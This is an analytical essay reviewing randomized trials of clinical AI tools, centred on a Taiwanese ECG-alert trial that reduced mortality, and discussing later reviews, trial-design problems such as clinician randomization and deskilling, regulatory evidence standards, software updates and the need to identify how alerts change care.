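In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. Their trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the doctor received the model's report, along with a warning if the patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. About one hospital patient in ten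 scored that high.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which deaths occur over time, was 0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.99. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol called the trial a milestone because none of the 88 earlier randomized trials he had just reviewed with colleagues had aimed mainly at reducing deaths.

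Almost all of the benefit was in the high-risk patients, among whom the hazard ratio was 0.69. Topol puts the gain at 7 lives per 100 of these patients, which implies that about 23 in 100 died within 90 days without an alert and 16 with one. If read as a prediction of death, the alert would therefore have been wrong about most high-risk patients, but alerting their doctors may still have been a good policy.

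It is unclear how the alerts helped. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and their deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. That accounts for only about two of the seven lives saved, so most of the people saved would have died of something other than heart disease. This is possible because many illnesses strain the heart, and in the control group the model's score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis. But Lin and colleagues say that exactly how the alerts worked has yet to be established, and Topol considers this the trial's main limitation.

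The result also calls for caution for more ordinary reasons. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect. The hospitals treated both groups at the same time, probably with the same intensive care beds. If doctors responded to alerts by giving some patients beds that control patients would otherwise have had, the alerts may have caused some of the deaths in the control group, and the trial would exaggerate the benefit of the alerts. The trial could also understate the benefit if the alerts made doctors more watchful with all their patients. Several of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the algorithm.

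Nobody seems to have repeated the trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, includes no other randomized trial that reported a reduction in deaths as its primary outcome. The closest thing to a replication comes from much the same Taiwanese group. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a different model, designed to detect hearts that pump weakly. With its help, doctors diagnosed this condition about 50% more often, but deaths did not noticeably fall (hazard ratio 1.00, interval 0.84 to 1.17). This doesn't refute the earlier result, since the model was different and the interval only narrowly excludes a benefit as large as the one Lin and colleagues found.

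Another kind of alert has also reduced deaths. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) describes a trial of a model that uses nurses' records to predict which patients will get worse. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, and that 0.55% of patients died in the hospital in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others. Nurses tend to check more often on patients who worry them, so the model may partly be passing on the nurses' concern to doctors. If so, the system could save lives without detecting anything the staff had missed.

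### What the reviews of 2026 add

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026), a review published in August, covers 31 randomized trials with about 1.69 million patients, 92% of whom were in the stethoscope trial. In 22 of the 31 trials, AI significantly improved the primary outcome, but that outcome was usually an intermediate one, such as how long a scan took or how many new diagnoses doctors made. Ong and colleagues count the primary outcome as a hard clinical endpoint in only three trials. One was the trial of electrocardiogram alerts. Another was a Chinese trial with 21,603 stroke patients, in which the rate of new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths over three months was about 26% lower in hospitals that used an AI decision aid.

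Ong and colleagues rated seven trials at low risk of bias, 15 as raising some concerns and nine at high risk. Clinicians usually knew whether they had access to the AI, which could easily affect how many tests they ordered. When the reviewers pooled three trials of AI that reads images, major heart and vascular events were 26% less common with AI. That result loses statistical significance if any one of the three trials is left out, and the reviewers rated the evidence for it as low-certainty.

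In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (October 2026), Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues cover medicine more broadly. They classified 40 of 54 trials as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. They based these labels partly on the investigators' own interpretations, which probably makes the tally a little generous. They found the most consistent benefits in chatbots and other tools that talk to patients, for example to help them manage a long-term illness. But in 12 trials the comparison group got nothing or went on a waiting list, and a tool can beat that without being better than a leaflet or a phone call from a nurse.

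Han and colleagues reviewed 86 trials and found positive primary results in 81% of them. That is suspiciously high, because we would expect 80% even if every tool worked and every trial had an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Some trials had easier targets and so a better chance than that, since a small study is enough to show that software speeds up a measurement. But some researchers with disappointing results probably also never published them.

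The lack of repetition is a bigger weakness. Ceccarelli and colleagues found no two trials that had tested the same system in the same clinical setting. Forty positive trials of one drug would leave little doubt that it worked, but these forty covered nearly as many tools, so most tools have only one trial, usually with a short follow-up. The results make it more likely that the next well-designed tool will help, but they can't replace repeated trials of the same tool.

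### Doctors are part of what the trial tests

Genin and Grote accept that randomized trials are necessary, but argue that drug trials are an incomplete guide to running them. Most of the early trials involved large numbers of patients but only four to eight clinicians. If researchers randomly split three senior and three junior doctors into two groups of three, one with AI and one without, there is a one in ten chance that all the senior doctors end up in the same group. The trial would then mostly compare senior doctors with junior ones. Genin and Grote recommend randomizing each doctor's patients instead, so that the same doctor works both with and without the AI. Lin and colleagues randomized individual patients in this way. However, doctors may apply what they learn from the AI to the patients they treat without it.

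Doctors may also try harder because they know the trial is comparing them with a machine. Genin and Grote call this the John Henry effect, after the railroad worker in folklore who died outworking a steam drill. In a trial of software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy, researchers tried to prevent the effect with a sham system. It drew boxes around bubbles, feces and folds in the bowel wall, which an observer pointed out to the doctor. Genin and Grote object that this exaggerates the software's benefit, because it compares doctors who have help with doctors who are deliberately misled. They would rather have a human expert in another room produce the alerts for the comparison group.

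The objection to the sham is a good one, but blinding may matter less here than in a drug trial. Drug researchers want to separate a pill's effect from the patient's belief in it. If a hospital adopts an AI tool, its doctors will know they are using it, so their enthusiasm or resentment is part of the policy the hospital wants to evaluate. But these attitudes change, and blinding can't fix that problem.

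Doctors in a short trial are still getting used to the software, and they may later learn to ignore it or come to depend on it. Genin and Grote describe a study in which less experienced dermatologists often gave up a confident diagnosis when the AI contradicted it, but gained a lot from the AI overall. Experienced dermatologists gained little, and when they dropped a confident diagnosis to agree with the AI, they tended to be wrong. Genin and Grote worry that junior doctors who rely on AI may never develop the expertise that their seniors brought to the trials and that made the tool safe to use.

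Some evidence now supports this worry. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed *without* AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancer, fell from 28% to 22%. Something else that changed over the same period may have caused the drop. A trial could test the worry properly by randomly withdrawing the AI from some doctors after a year and measuring how well they perform.

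A tool that doctors use well in one place may fail in another. Google tried its system for detecting diabetic eye disease in eleven clinics in Thailand, where nurses took many of the photographs in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images because their quality was too low, and staff asked those patients to come back another day. Neither extrapolating from a trial at a university hospital nor knowing more about the retina would have revealed this problem.

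Polyp detection also illustrates the difficulty with surrogates. Genin and Grote point out that the software in the colonoscopy trials mostly helped doctors find very small polyps, whose importance for preventing cancer is debatable. Removing them has risks, so a higher detection rate could mean fewer cancers or just more procedures. A defender of these trials can reply that polyps take years to become cancer, and that waiting for cancer outcomes would delay every new tool until it was obsolete. That is a fair point for a tool that does what doctors already try to do, such as finding large adenomas, but it is weaker for a tool that mostly finds things whose treatment nobody has tested.

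### What regulators ask for, and what happens after an update

Regulators don't generally require randomized trials of clinical AI tools. In the United States, where most models reach the market as equivalents of existing devices, the evidence is often a test of accuracy on stored scans. The European Union requires a clinical evaluation, but for most software that doesn't have to include a randomized trial. American law does regulate opaque software more closely in one respect. Some software that advises doctors is exempt from medical device rules, but only if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyzes medical images or electrocardiograms can't qualify for this exemption.

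In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published evidence on 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorized. They found randomized trials for 22 (about 4%) and no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). The FDA's list has more than doubled since then, so these percentages may have changed.

A figure of 4% would be unacceptable for drugs, but many of these devices do modest jobs, such as sharpening an image or measuring a heart chamber, and running a mortality trial for each of them would be wasteful. The case for requiring a trial is much stronger when a tool changes who gets treated or replaces a human check, as it did in MASAI for the mammograms that only one radiologist read.

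The existing trials are also hard to appraise. Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, found 46 tools for appraising clinical studies of AI, of which 26 are guides to what a report should include and only two assess the risk of bias. This gap matters less for randomized trials, because reviewers can use the ordinary tools for judging trials, as Ong and colleagues did. But those tools don't cover whether the software changed during the trial, and Ong and colleagues found that trial reports often don't mention which version the doctors used.

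The software version matters because a trial can last longer than the life of a product. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of the Transpara software, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The women had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the main result came out in 2026. A hospital that buys the software because of that result will probably get a later version. If the FDA accepts a company's plan for changing a model and testing the changes, the company can make those changes without a new application. The tests mostly measure the model's performance, not what happens to patients.

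It may be reasonable to accept a new version of a model without a new trial. Regulators approve a generic drug without a trial with deaths as the outcome, once the company shows that the pill contains the same drug as the original and produces the same levels in the blood, because its effects after that must be the same. A company could similarly run the old and new versions of a model on the same mammograms. But two versions could each find 80% of the cancers and still miss different ones. If the new version finds more slow-growing cancers and fewer dangerous ones, its accuracy will look the same but it will benefit women less. The company would have to compare which kinds of cancer each version finds, and knowing which kinds matter takes some knowledge of how breast cancer develops.

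### What knowing the pathway would add

Genin and Grote say that researchers with a positive trial should also try to find the mechanism behind the result, and they cite Russo and Williamson in support. The mechanism they have in mind is an "institutional and procedural pathway", meaning the steps by which the software's output changed what people in the hospital did. They don't mean a mechanism in the patient's body or the model's computation.

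At least two pathways fit the results for the electrocardiogram alerts. The model may have detected signs of danger that doctors couldn't see, so that the right patients went to intensive care in time. Or the alerts may simply have prompted doctors to pay more attention to sick patients, in which case the hospital might not need a neural network. Lin and colleagues report that the model's scores rose with age, heart rate and a standard early-warning score that nurses can work out by hand. Their trial compared AI alerts with no alerts, so it can't show whether alerts based on those simpler measures would have saved as many people.

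The answer affects how much other hospitals could gain from the alerts. If the benefit came from moving patients into intensive care, a hospital whose intensive care unit is always full would probably gain little. If it came from closer attention on the ward, that hospital might gain as much as the ones in Taiwan. The timing and display of the alerts could matter too. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* attributes faster treatment of heart attacks partly to showing doctors the AI's reading immediately after the recording, but warns that faster treatment doesn't always improve patient outcomes.

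MASAI leaves a similar question open. Radiologists may have found more cancers because the software marked suspicious spots, or because a high score made them look harder. If the marks account for most of the increase, a clinic could add them to ordinary double reading and perhaps find even more cancers.

Ong and colleagues complain that none of their 31 trials included a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Such an analysis would be a start, but it loses the benefit of the trial's randomization. Doctors decide which of the alerted patients go to intensive care, so those who go differ from those who don't. It would be more convincing to run another trial that randomly assigns patients to AI alerts, alerts from the simple score or no alerts, and counts the deaths in each group. That trial would provide difference-making evidence about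 the pathway without anyone having to explain the neural network.
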